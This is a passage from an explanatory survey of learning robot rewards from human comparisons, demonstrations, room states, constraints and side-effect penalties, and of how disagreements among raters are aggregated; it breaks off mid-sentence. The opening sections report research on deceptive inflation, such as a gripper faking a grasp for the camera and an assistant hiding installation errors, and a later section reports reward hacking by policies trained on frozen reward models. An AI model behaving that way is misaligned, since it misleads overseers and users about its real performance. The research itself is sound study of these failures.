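Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a false one is worth 0, but they look identical from the camera's position. If the rater thinks such a clip has an 80% chance of showing a real grasp, both grasps receive a learned reward of 0.8. Now suppose that 40% of attempts at a real grasp visibly fail and receive a reward of 0. Real attempts then average 0.48, while the false grasp receives 0.8 every time. A robot that maximises the learned reward will choose the false grasp, and more comparisons from the same camera will reinforce that choice.

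Assuming that the same situation always looks the same to the rater, Lang and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way, if it falls short of the best possible policy, must have at least one of two faults. Neither fault requires the machine to intend anything. One is *deceptive inflation*, where the policy leads the rater to overestimate its performance by more than the best policy would. The gripper is an example. The other is *overjustification*, where the policy gives up some real performance to make a better impression, like a cleaning robot that wastes time holding every cup up to the camera.

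In their own example, a software assistant hides the error messages from a failed installation, and the user sees no errors and assumes it worked. They suggest that the learning algorithm could account for what the person can and cannot see. This improved results in small experiments, but it requires knowing what the person believes about the hidden part, which is difficult in practice. Better camera angles are a simpler fix for a gripper, but probably not for a whole room, where some damage may be inside a cupboard.

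### Combining comparisons with demonstrations

Comparisons also work badly when all the early behaviour is about equally bad. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player that moves at random almost never reaches anything that scores, so nearly every pair of clips is a tie. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this by first training the policy to imitate demonstrations from an expert game tester, then improving it using comparisons of its own clips. In some runs they also generated comparisons automatically, by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than a clip of the early policy.

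The table shows scores for six of the nine games they tested. A program answered 6,800 comparisons per game. The last column includes the automatic comparisons.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
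| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

Demonstrations helped most in games where random play makes no progress. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played poorly and the policy stayed too close to the expert's example. About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the policy to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and the policy far outscored the expert at Pong and Enduro.

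Human raters were less effective than the program in several games. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the machine sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the machine became passive. They also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the machine was heading somewhere promising. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the machine repeats the same fruitless movement.

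These problems are easy to miss in experiments where a program gives perfect answers. The benchmark *B-Pref* therefore uses simulated raters that make controlled mistakes, as described in *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour.

Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new policies from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and the maze game Hero, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. The new policies were reward hacking, exploiting loopholes that the original policies had never reached or that raters had corrected along the way. When raters kept answering questions during training, the researchers saw only temporary reward hacking. A reward model that has worked once therefore does not reliably define the task, and people may need to keep judging behaviour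 whenever a new policy learns from it.

### Ranking poor attempts to beat the best one

People can also compare demonstrations. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods fit a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which limits the robot to the demonstrator's level. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

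Suppose a room has ten patches of dirt, and four recordings show someone removing one, two, three and four of them. A person ranks the recordings by how many patches were removed. A robot that imitates the best recording removes four patches. A reward that increases with each patch removed also explains the ranking, and a robot that maximises this reward removes all ten.

The T-REX method uses the Bradley-Terry loss to fit a reward to parts of the ranked recordings, then trains a policy on the finished reward. Ranking 12 recordings takes at most 66 comparisons, one for each pair, and nobody has to answer questions during training. In the main tests, the recordings came from partly trained programs, not people, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores.

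| Task | Best recording | Policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert (score) | 800 | 32,346 |
| Breakout (score) | 32 | 221 |
| Pong (score) | −6 | −2 |
| Hero (score) | 13,235 | 0 |
| Hopper moving forward, worst recordings (distance) | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Four-legged "Ant", better recordings (distance) | 54.6 | 7.3 |

The policy beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games, counting the best of three training runs per game. The Q\*bert result is partly luck, because the learned reward predicted the true score poorly there but the policy happened to find a repeatable trick for scoring points.

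When online workers ranked the recordings, they agreed with the true order on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but the policy still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. When the recordings came from human novices and were ranked by score, the policy beat the best novice in three of five games. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which involve finding a way through a maze and balancing several goals.

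However, more than one reward can fit the same ranking. If the better cleaners also spent longer in the room, a reward for staying there fits the ranking as well as a reward for removing dirt. Something similar happened in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies of 2017. In both cases, the researchers had fixed the reward before training the policy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX in general for this, since the policy may reach states that the recordings never covered.

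A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), does not need people to rank anything. Its method trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions, and ranks the noisier attempts lower. *Imitating the Imperfect* points out that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks. The 2019 method also needs a demonstration to copy, and there was none for Hopper's backflip.

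### Use in language models

Training on human comparisons later became best known for its use in language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the method moved from games and simulated robots to summarising text, following instructions and ChatGPT. People compare two written answers instead of two clips, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn a higher reward. By 2026, this was one of several stages of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes rewards that software can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, as the dominant approach for models that reason or act as agents. Human comparisons remain viable for more subjective tasks, according to *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026), and Lambert associates them mainly with style and other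 preferences that are hard to quantify. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer alternative for open-ended tasks, in which a language model scores each answer against a rubric of explicit criteria. The reward then depends heavily on how well that model judges.

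## Learning what a cleaning robot should leave undisturbed

A competent person rarely breaks anything while cleaning, so recordings of their work contain few examples of what a robot should avoid. In the earlier example with three cleaning routes, the vase penalty came from the one attempt in ten that broke a vase. A hundred recordings without a breakage could mean that the person takes care around vases, or that no vase was ever in the way. Comparisons have a similar gap, because a person can't reject a clip of a robot breaking a vase until a robot has broken one, if only in simulation.

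The state in which people have left a room and the short cuts they don't take are two other kinds of evidence that might help fill this gap.

### Treating a room as the result of past choices

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposed that a robot could learn people's preferences from one look at a room before it starts work. People have already arranged the room to suit themselves, so its state is evidence of what they want. The method is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP).

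The main example in "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" is a small grid with a vase, some carpets and a purple door. Alice asks the robot to go to the door but forgets to mention the vase, which stands on the shortest path. Because the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that Alice has probably been walking around it on purpose. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point while crossing the room. The carpets provide much less evidence, since they look the same whether or not Alice likes walking on them.

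RLSP treats the room as the last frame of a demonstration whose earlier frames are missing. If Alice's reward weights are w, the probability of finding the room in its present state s₀ is:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past | w)

The sum runs over every past that ends in s₀, where a past is a sequence of states and actions over the previous T steps. The probability of one past is:

P(past | w) = P(first state) × Π P(action | state, w) × P(next state | state, action)

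The product Π runs over the steps. RLSP assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational and uses maximum causal entropy to predict her actions. It searches for the weights that make s₀ most probable. For each possible past, it calculates how the weights should change to make that past more likely, as if it were a recorded demonstration. It averages these changes, giving more influence to more probable pasts, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The calculation goes through the time steps in order, which avoids listing every past.

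### How much an intact vase proves

Suppose Alice has spent 20 steps in the room. If she is indifferent to the vase, she has a 10% chance of breaking it at each step. If she cares about it, she never breaks it. The probabilities of finding it intact are then:

- Indifferent: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12
- Cares: 1

The intact vase therefore favours "cares" by about 8 to 1. A robot that considered both explanations equally likely beforehand should now be about 89% sure that Alice cares. If Alice has a 1% chance of accidentally breaking the vase at each step even when she cares, the ratio is still almost 7 to 1.

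Now suppose the vase is in a far corner, where an indifferent Alice would have only a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. It would survive all 20 steps with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so its survival is only about 1.2 times as likely if she cares about it as if she doesn't. The robot goes from 50% to only 55% sure that she cares, even though she may have put the vase in the corner because it is precious.

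An intact vase, like recordings of a very careful cleaner, can show that Alice cares about the vase without showing how much. Shah and colleagues' method assumes in advance that large weights are unlikely, and this assumption largely determines the size of the penalty for breaking the vase.

### Adding the inferred reward to the stated one

The robot still has to do what Alice asked, so Shah and colleagues add the two rewards together:

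final reward = inferred reward + λ × stated reward

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the stated reward counts relative to the inferred reward. Suppose breaking the vase loses 2 points under the inferred reward, and the shortcut that breaks it gains 2 points under the stated reward. With λ at 0.5, the shortcut gains 1 point and loses 2, so the robot goes around the vase. With λ at 2, it gains 4 points and loses 2, so the robot breaks the vase. The researchers tuned λ for every method they tested. A householder would find this harder because they would have no true reward to check the results against.

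The two rewards tend to conflict, because Alice is asking for a change to a room that the inferred reward treats as already good. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest separating the task Alice was doing from the things she wanted to stay the same, and using only the latter. Most people want their vases intact whatever they are doing, so observing several people, or one person doing several tasks, might help distinguish these preferences from the task. When the rewards conflict, the robot could also ask Alice what she wants.

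### What the gridworld tests found

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with following the stated reward alone and with two general penalties for changing the environment. One applied to any change in the listed features. The other, *relative reachability*, applied when the robot made states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
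|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the path | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and Alice says so | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and Alice doesn't say so | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
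| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train test, the robot penalized for changed features immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position, since the train would have been there whatever Alice wanted. In the apple test, the robot found two apples in a basket that had started empty. Apples don't get into baskets by themselves, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted them picked, and the robot picked more.

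In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so RLSP correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because using up a battery looks nearly the same as wanting to get rid of it. This mistake did no harm in the test, but it might in a house with a drawer full of spare batteries.

Shah and colleagues designed these tests to show what RLSP can and cannot do, so the number of successes doesn't indicate how often it would work in a home. They also gave RLSP a list of features that included the number of broken vases. A designer therefore still has to think of including broken vases as a feature, but doesn't have to decide how bad it is to break one.

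### Far vases, messy rooms and other limits

The robot broke the far vase because Alice had no reason to go near it on the way from her known starting point to her goal. When the researchers instead set RLSP to allow for any starting point, the robot avoided the vase. Some of Alice's possible routes now passed the vase, so finding it intact was evidence that she cared about it. This is not a dependable solution, because the robot did better by having less information about Alice.

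RLSP also requires an assumption about how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, RLSP learns little and the robot mostly follows the stated reward. If it is too long, RLSP still learns what to avoid but may miss what to do, because picking only two apples in 100 steps, for example, suggests that Alice doesn't want apples very much.

The method needs to know the probable result of every action to distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway, and a robot can't learn how a room works from a single view of it. Shah and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume this knowledge or to rely on hand-written features.

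A messy room is the most awkward case for a cleaning robot. If Alice had strongly wanted the room tidy and had the time, she would have tidied it. RLSP has no way to represent a person who is too busy, so it infers that she doesn't care much about tidiness, or even that she wants the mess. This is the opposite of what she wants when she asks a robot to clean.

Signs of effort may help a robot distinguish what to leave undisturbed from what to clean up. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of an elaborate house of cards in a room. A visitor knows not to knock it down, because nobody would have built it without caring about it. Dust gathers without effort, so a dusty shelf is no evidence that someone wants dust. A pile of papers is harder to interpret, because someone could have spent an hour sorting it or just emptied a bag.

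### Simulating the past for moving robots

RLSP's exact calculation only works when a computer can go through every state. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended it to simulated robots by sampling likely pasts. Their version, Deep RLSP, repeats these steps:

1. Start from the observed state. One network guesses the last action and another guesses the state before it. Repeat this to go further back.
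2. From the earliest state reached, run the current policy forwards.
3. Subtract the feature totals of the forward run from those of the backward run, and change the reward weights in proportion to the difference.
4. Retrain the policy on the new reward.

If the robot finds an intact vase but the current reward favours breaking it, the vase is intact in the backward run and broken in the forward run. The update then raises the reward for intact vases. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which a third network learns beforehand by compressing descriptions of states. Lindner and colleagues kept the reward this simple because a more flexible network could fit a single state by rewarding only that exact state.

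To test the method, the researchers trained policies on known rewards. Deep RLSP then had to work out how each policy behaved from a single state of that behaviour. The table shows the average true reward over three training runs. "Similarity" is a simpler method that rewards the robot for staying close to the observed state, without simulating the past. The last column shows generative adversarial imitation learning, which also received an action and the next state.

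| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Similarity | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Half-Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Half-Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper moving forwards, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful in every task, but the similarity method did better in three of the four. A single state in these simulators includes the speed of every part, so it shows which way the robot is running, whereas a photograph of a room doesn't record speeds.

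Simulating the past mattered more for unusual skills. From one state of Half-Cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forward, though the robot sometimes fell over. The similarity method produced nothing like it. Deep RLSP needed 50 states to learn a jumping gait, probably because a single mid-air state could be part of many jumps. The researchers judged both skills by watching videos.

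These experiments test reproducing a skill rather than avoiding damage. Deep RLSP matched the original method on the small grids, but only with the hand-written features. Lindner and Shah say that a promising direction for later work is to learn rules such as "don't break the vase", and they doubt that their simple way of learning features and models would work for real robots. Lindner and colleagues also note that several people usually share a space, but their method attributes the state of the space to one person.

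### Inferring rules from the short cuts people avoid

A detour can also be evidence that someone is following a rule, for example when they walk around a patch of floor although crossing it would be quicker. *Constraint inference* searches for forbidden states or actions that would explain such behaviour. A constraint rules out a state or action completely, whereas enough reward can outweigh a penalty.

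Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the robot already knows the ordinary reward, such as reaching the door in few steps. With a set of constraints C, the probability of the demonstrations is:

P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(R(trajectory)) / Z(C)

Here the product runs over the demonstrations, R is the known reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that C allows. The probability is zero if any demonstration breaks a constraint. Forbidding a route that nobody took makes Z(C) smaller, so the demonstrations become more probable. The best constraint removes the most expected behaviour without removing any observed behaviour.

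Suppose three routes lead to a door. The direct one crosses a freshly mopped patch and takes 4 steps, a detour takes 6, and a third route takes 10. If each step costs 1, the formula predicts that a person will take the detour about 12% of the time. Forbidding the mopped patch raises this to 98%. Forbidding only the longest route leaves it at about 12%, since almost nobody would take that route. If a recording shows the person taking the detour, the method will forbid the mopped patch but not the longest route.

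The algorithm adds one constraint at a time and recalculates its predictions after each. It stops when another constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. Without a threshold, it could forbid everything the person happened not to do.

On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found constraints that matched the true ones, except that it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Nobody would have made that move, because the goal was to the right. Scobee and Sastry also learned the ordinary reward from people crossing a space with no obstacle, then analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor of the same space. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three free squares as forbidden.

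A single careless demonstration can prevent the method from learning a rule. If one volunteer had stepped on the obstacle, for example, the method could no longer have forbidden that square. It therefore suits walls better than household rules, which people occasionally break.

### Constraint inference in 2026

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* deals with people who have different preferences but follow the same rules. In its main example, simulated walkers cross a grid. Some prefer grass and others prefer rocks, but none can enter water. The algorithm sorts 20 unlabelled recordings into two groups, learns a reward for each group, and looks for forbidden squares that would explain the behaviour of both. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that nobody had visited.

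On a 5-by-5 grid, the method's average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. But over 50 repeated tests, a version that assumed everyone had the same preferences did almost as well, with an error of 0.027 against 0.023 for the full method. Separating the groups therefore accounts for little of the improvement.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method for learning what a robot must not do without needing real accidents as examples. The method uses safe demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, then simulates small changes to the demonstrated actions and keeps those that would have earned more reward than the expert did. If the expert made the best permitted choices, any higher-reward alternative must break a rule, so the method uses these alternatives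 as examples of forbidden behaviour.

Across four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method, which also learned from recordings that could include violations, averaged 0.43. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with that earlier method. A four-legged robot still broke its constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from 82.

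This approach depends on the expert having a good reason for every detour. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) describes competent people who take inefficient routes because the controls limit them. A person steering a robot by joystick might go the long way around a table only because tight turns are difficult. Zhang and colleagues' method could then mistake the quicker route for a forbidden one.

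Inferring constraints from demonstrations also requires a correct reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same demonstrations, so most methods assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints. Someone who always avoids a rug may be obeying a rule or just dislike walking on it. The difference matters when the only way to reach a fire extinguisher is across the rug.

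Constraint inference has a similar problem to the far vase, since it learns little about places where people have no reason to go. More demonstrations may help if they cover new places. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an active method, in which the learner helps choose what it learns from, and tests it in simulation and on a real seven-jointed arm.

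### Penalising change in general

A general penalty needs no evidence about what people want. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's reward at each step as:

task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, it is large enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let the robot break eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

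If the baseline is the room as the robot found it, the robot may prevent changes that other people want. In one test, a robot with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Krakovna and colleagues expected RLSP to interfere similarly, because it also relies on the starting state. It didn't do so in the toy train test, but none of its tests included a person waiting to eat, as the sushi test did.

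If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, the robot may undo its own good work. In another test, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing *at that moment* avoided both faults in these tests. But a robot driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would get no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

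The measure of distance matters as well. A penalty that only checks whether the robot can restore the baseline is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability corrects this by counting how many states become harder to reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead measure how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

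penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the most reward the robot could expect to collect for goal i after a given choice. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, so even randomly generated goals can produce a useful penalty. As few as five random goals were enough in some of the small grids.

Someone must still set the strength of any such penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts it during use to control the long-run rate of bad outcomes, which requires a way to recognise those outcomes. A stronger penalty can also make a machine less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), penalising software agents for favours that harmed an absent team cut the rate of harm in risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

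Cleaning is an especially hard case for these penalties because the task is to change the room, often irreversibly. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each piece of paper it removes from the floor, and it finds a sweet wrapper and a receipt. Burning either is equally irreversible, and if the penalty is the same for both, no value of β makes the robot throw away the wrapper and keep the receipt. The robot needs evidence about what the owner values, but RLSP can't easily distinguish a receipt on the floor from rubbish either. The penalty does protect the vase in the far corner, where the state of the room and people's usual routes provide little evidence. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which states matter most, so that the penalty could be heavier for a vase than for a wrapper.

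## When people disagree about what counts as done well

There was little disagreement about the 2017 backflip, because the researchers who wanted the flip also made the comparisons. A reward model for a product would learn from many raters, who won't all agree.

Gymnastics provides thousands of measurements of how much experts disagree when they judge flips. Judges follow a rulebook called the Code of Points. *Judging the judges*, an Olympics.com interview with Hugues Mercier, who develops statistical tools for the sport's federation, explains the scoring. One panel adds up the set values of the hardest moves in a routine. Another starts from 10 and subtracts points for faults in execution, such as bent legs or a fall. The code therefore covers much of the good form that OpenAI's formula for Hopper left out, but a machine couldn't use it directly as a reward function because someone still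 has to spot the faults.

### How far expert judges differ

Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, analysed execution marks from 21 international competitions held between 2013 and 2016, including 78,696 marks in artistic gymnastics. They took the median mark for each performance as an estimate of its true quality, c, and measured how far each judge was from it. The typical size of the error (its standard deviation, σ) closely followed a curve:

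σ(c) = α + βe^(γc)

They fitted the constants α, β and γ separately for each apparatus. Judges agreed more closely on better performances. In the interview, Mercier says this is because an outstanding routine has few faults to deduct, while a mediocre one has many, and judges may interpret each one differently.

How much error is normal also depends on the apparatus. Mercier considers an error of 0.3 or 0.4 normal for a pommel horse routine worth 7.5, but he calls a mark of 9.5 instead of 9.1 on the vault "an outrageous difference". Mercier and Heiniger therefore divide each judge's error by σ(c) before comparing judges.

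Errors of this size matter when two performances are close. Suppose two routines deserve 8.0 and 8.2, and each mark has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. One judge will rank them correctly about 68% of the time, and the average mark of seven such judges will be right about 89% of the time. At the 2023 World Championships, seven judges marked execution, and the score was the average of the middle three marks.

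This only works if the judges make different mistakes. Mercier and Heiniger cite an experiment in which judges who could see each other's marks adjusted their own to match, and competitions now put screens between the judges' tables. Using more judges also seems to work better than using a select few. The federation gave extra power to hand-picked "reference judges", but Mercier and Heiniger found these judges no more accurate than the rest of the panel.

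If the median is the measure of quality, a judge who is right when the others are wrong looks inaccurate. The figures therefore measure agreement, and they can't show whether the whole panel is wrong about good form.

### When the standard itself differs

A companion study by Heiniger and Mercier (2018), also titled *Judging the Judges*, covered eight sports, including diving, figure skating and ski jumping. In seven of them, judges agreed more as performances approached perfection, but in dressage, where riders guide horses through set movements, they agreed less. Heiniger and Mercier think the simplest explanation is that dressage judges have different ideas of what a good performance is, though they also mention vague guidelines and judges who don't apply them.

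The two patterns correspond roughly to the two meanings of "subjective". If judges share a standard but sometimes miss faults, their marks should converge when there are few faults to miss. If they want different things, they will still disagree after the faults are removed. A designer who has ratings from several people can use this to test which kind of disagreement they have, although the test can't separate a real difference in taste from a badly written instruction.

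Parts of gymnastics may have a similar problem. In *The Judging of Artistry Components in Female Gymnastics*, Bučar Pajek, Kovač and colleagues studied the artistry marks that five judges gave 194 gymnasts on the balance beam at the 2011 World Championships. The average total deduction ranged from 0.18 to 0.39 points, and the judges varied widely in how many gymnasts they penalised for the same component. The study notes that the scoring code defines artistry relatively poorly.

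### Learning one person's idea of tidy

Householders have no shared standard like gymnastics' Code of Points, and many of their disagreements come from different preferences rather than mistakes. *My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) gives the example of a favourite book, which one person wants on the shelf and another wants within reach on the table.

Their system, NeatNet, learns a person's style from rooms they have arranged. One network compresses an arrangement into a short list of numbers, the *preference vector*, which might reflect whether the person is left-handed or likes objects close together. A second network uses the vector to predict a position for each object. Training adjusts both networks to reproduce people's arrangements:

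loss = squared position error + β × (distance of the vector from a standard distribution)

The vector is too short to store every position, so the networks must learn habits that affect many objects at once. NeatNet also uses the names of objects. It can predict where someone would keep the pepper from where they keep the salt, because the two words appear in similar contexts. Like the helicopter project, it learns a target rather than a reward function, though a designer could reward a robot for getting close to that target.

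Kapelyukh and Johns collected arrangements from 75 people through a web simulator, which took each person about five minutes. They trained NeatNet on arrangements from 67 of these people and tested it on the other eight, who rated the results from 0 to 10 by their own standards. In two of the scenes, people had to sort objects into two lines, by either shape or colour. The table shows ratings for scenes that the test user had already arranged.

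| Method | Sorting scene 1 | Sorting scene 2 | Dining table | Office desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position across training users | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.34 | 2.22 |
| NeatNet with a neutral preference vector | 4.50 | 3.75 | 2.58 | 3.70 |
| Most likely layout, not personalised | – | – | 6.98 | 7.82 |
| Copy of the user's own arrangement | 8.75 | 7.50 | 8.60 | 9.18 |
| NeatNet | 8.75 | 8.25 | 9.12 | 8.90 |

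Averaging positions gave poor results everywhere. If half the users put the red cube at the left end of a line and half at the right, the average is in the middle, where nobody wants it. The third method looks for a *likely* arrangement instead of an average one, and scored 7 to 8 without knowing anything about the user. Much of what makes a table or desk tidy therefore seems common to most people, and personal style accounts for the last point or two.

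NeatNet's advantage over copying is small given that only eight people took part in the test, and copying did better on the desk. A robot that only has to restore a room could remember where everything was. The preference vector should be more useful when the robot finds an object that the user has never put away.

### Rules inferred from a few examples

*TidyBot* (2023) expresses a person's preferences in words. The system gives a language model lists of objects and places, with some examples of where things go, and asks it to summarise the pattern. In one prompt, dried figs and macadamia nuts go in a plastic box, and vinegar and peanut oil go on the middle rack. A reasonable summary is that dried fruit and nuts go in the box and bottled liquids go on the middle rack, so a new bottle of olive oil would go on the middle rack too.

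The user can read such a rule and correct it, which is much harder with a preference vector. But a few examples usually fit several rules. The protein bar shows that the box isn't for all snacks, but the examples don't show whether it is for dry food in general or only for fruit and nuts. The language model has to guess from what is usual, so it is likely to be least accurate for people with unusual habits.

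In *RoboTidy* (2025), a robot scans the containers in a room, and a language model infers sorting rules from their contents instead of from the user's examples. This is a simpler form of inferring preferences from the state of a room, and it has the same weakness, since a drawer full of junk looks like evidence that junk belongs there. RoboTidy's test data lists several acceptable containers for some objects, in order of priority, so a robot doesn't fail for choosing a reasonable alternative.

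*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four reasons people put an object somewhere: the place is practical, it is convenient given the person's habits, similar things are there, or such things normally go there. These reasons could be features of a reward function. Two people who keep their mugs in different places might then differ only in how much weight they give to convenience.

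A robot also has to decide how much to trust what it has learned about one person. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) studies this for 15 easily misplaced items, such as keys and phones. Its search policy combines a general estimate of where people leave an item with an estimate based on the resident's traits, and the balance depends on how much the item's location varies between people. The personal estimate shortens the search when habits vary, but mostly adds noise when nearly everyone keeps the item in the same place.

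### What one reward model does with many people

A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons has to give each option a single number, even when people disagree about that option. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that number represents. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's answers but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity.

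They proved that the usual training method, based on the Bradley-Terry model, ranks options by their average share of wins against the alternatives. This is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any option any reward, and raters who see every pair equally often.

Training converges when each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, much as maximum-entropy methods match feature totals. An option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted number of wins, so it must also have won more often.

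Suppose a robot has to put mugs on the open shelf (A), in the cupboard (B) or in the drawer (C). 55% of respondents rank the places A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of respondents who prefer each place to each of the others.

| Place | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open shelf | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B, cupboard | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
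| C, drawer | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

The reward model gives the cupboard a higher reward than the shelf, although a majority of people prefer the shelf. If the shelf has a reward of 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for the cupboard and −0.99 for the drawer. With these rewards, the model predicts that 63% of people prefer the cupboard to the shelf, but only 45% do. A designer could find this error by checking the predictions for each pair against people's actual choices, but not by looking only at the final ranking.

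*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. That happens to the shelf here because the drawer is one of the options, even though the drawer is nobody's first choice. Without the drawer, the shelf wins by 55% to 45%. The robot's decision about the mugs can therefore depend on which bad options it showed people.

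Raters can also exploit the rule. If everyone in the majority falsely claims to prefer the drawer to the cupboard, the cupboard's total falls to 0.90 and the shelf wins with 1.10. Just over 35% of all raters would have to lie for this to work. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives people an incentive to misreport what they want.

The cupboard may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last. Whether it is better depends on how strongly people feel, which their choices don't show. Suppose the majority values the shelf at 3, the cupboard at 2 and the drawer at 0, while the minority values the cupboard at 10, the drawer at 2 and the shelf at 0. The average is then 5.6 for the cupboard and 1.65 for the shelf. If the majority instead values the shelf at 10 and the minority values the cupboard at only 3, the average is 2.45 for the cupboard and 5.5 for the shelf. Every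 comparison is the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no learning method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone when some context is hidden.

The result doesn't transfer exactly to a robot in training. The clips come from its current behaviour, so people don't see every pair equally often, and the selection changes as the robot learns. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* makes a similar point about language models, whose possible answers are far more varied than a fixed list of candidates. The Borda count is best understood as the result under ideal conditions, and there is no reason to expect a fairer result in practice.

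### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to train a separate reward model for each person. Each person then has to supply enough comparisons to train a whole model, and the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study completed only a few dozen. NeatNet needs less data from each person because it shares most of the model between users and learns only a short vector for each, but it relies on the training group including people with similar habits. Separate models also don't help when two people share a kitchen and want the mugs in different places.

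Another remedy is to predict a *spread* of rewards for each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to output either a mean and a variance or a full set of probabilities. In the simpler version, the predicted probability that someone prefers a to b is:

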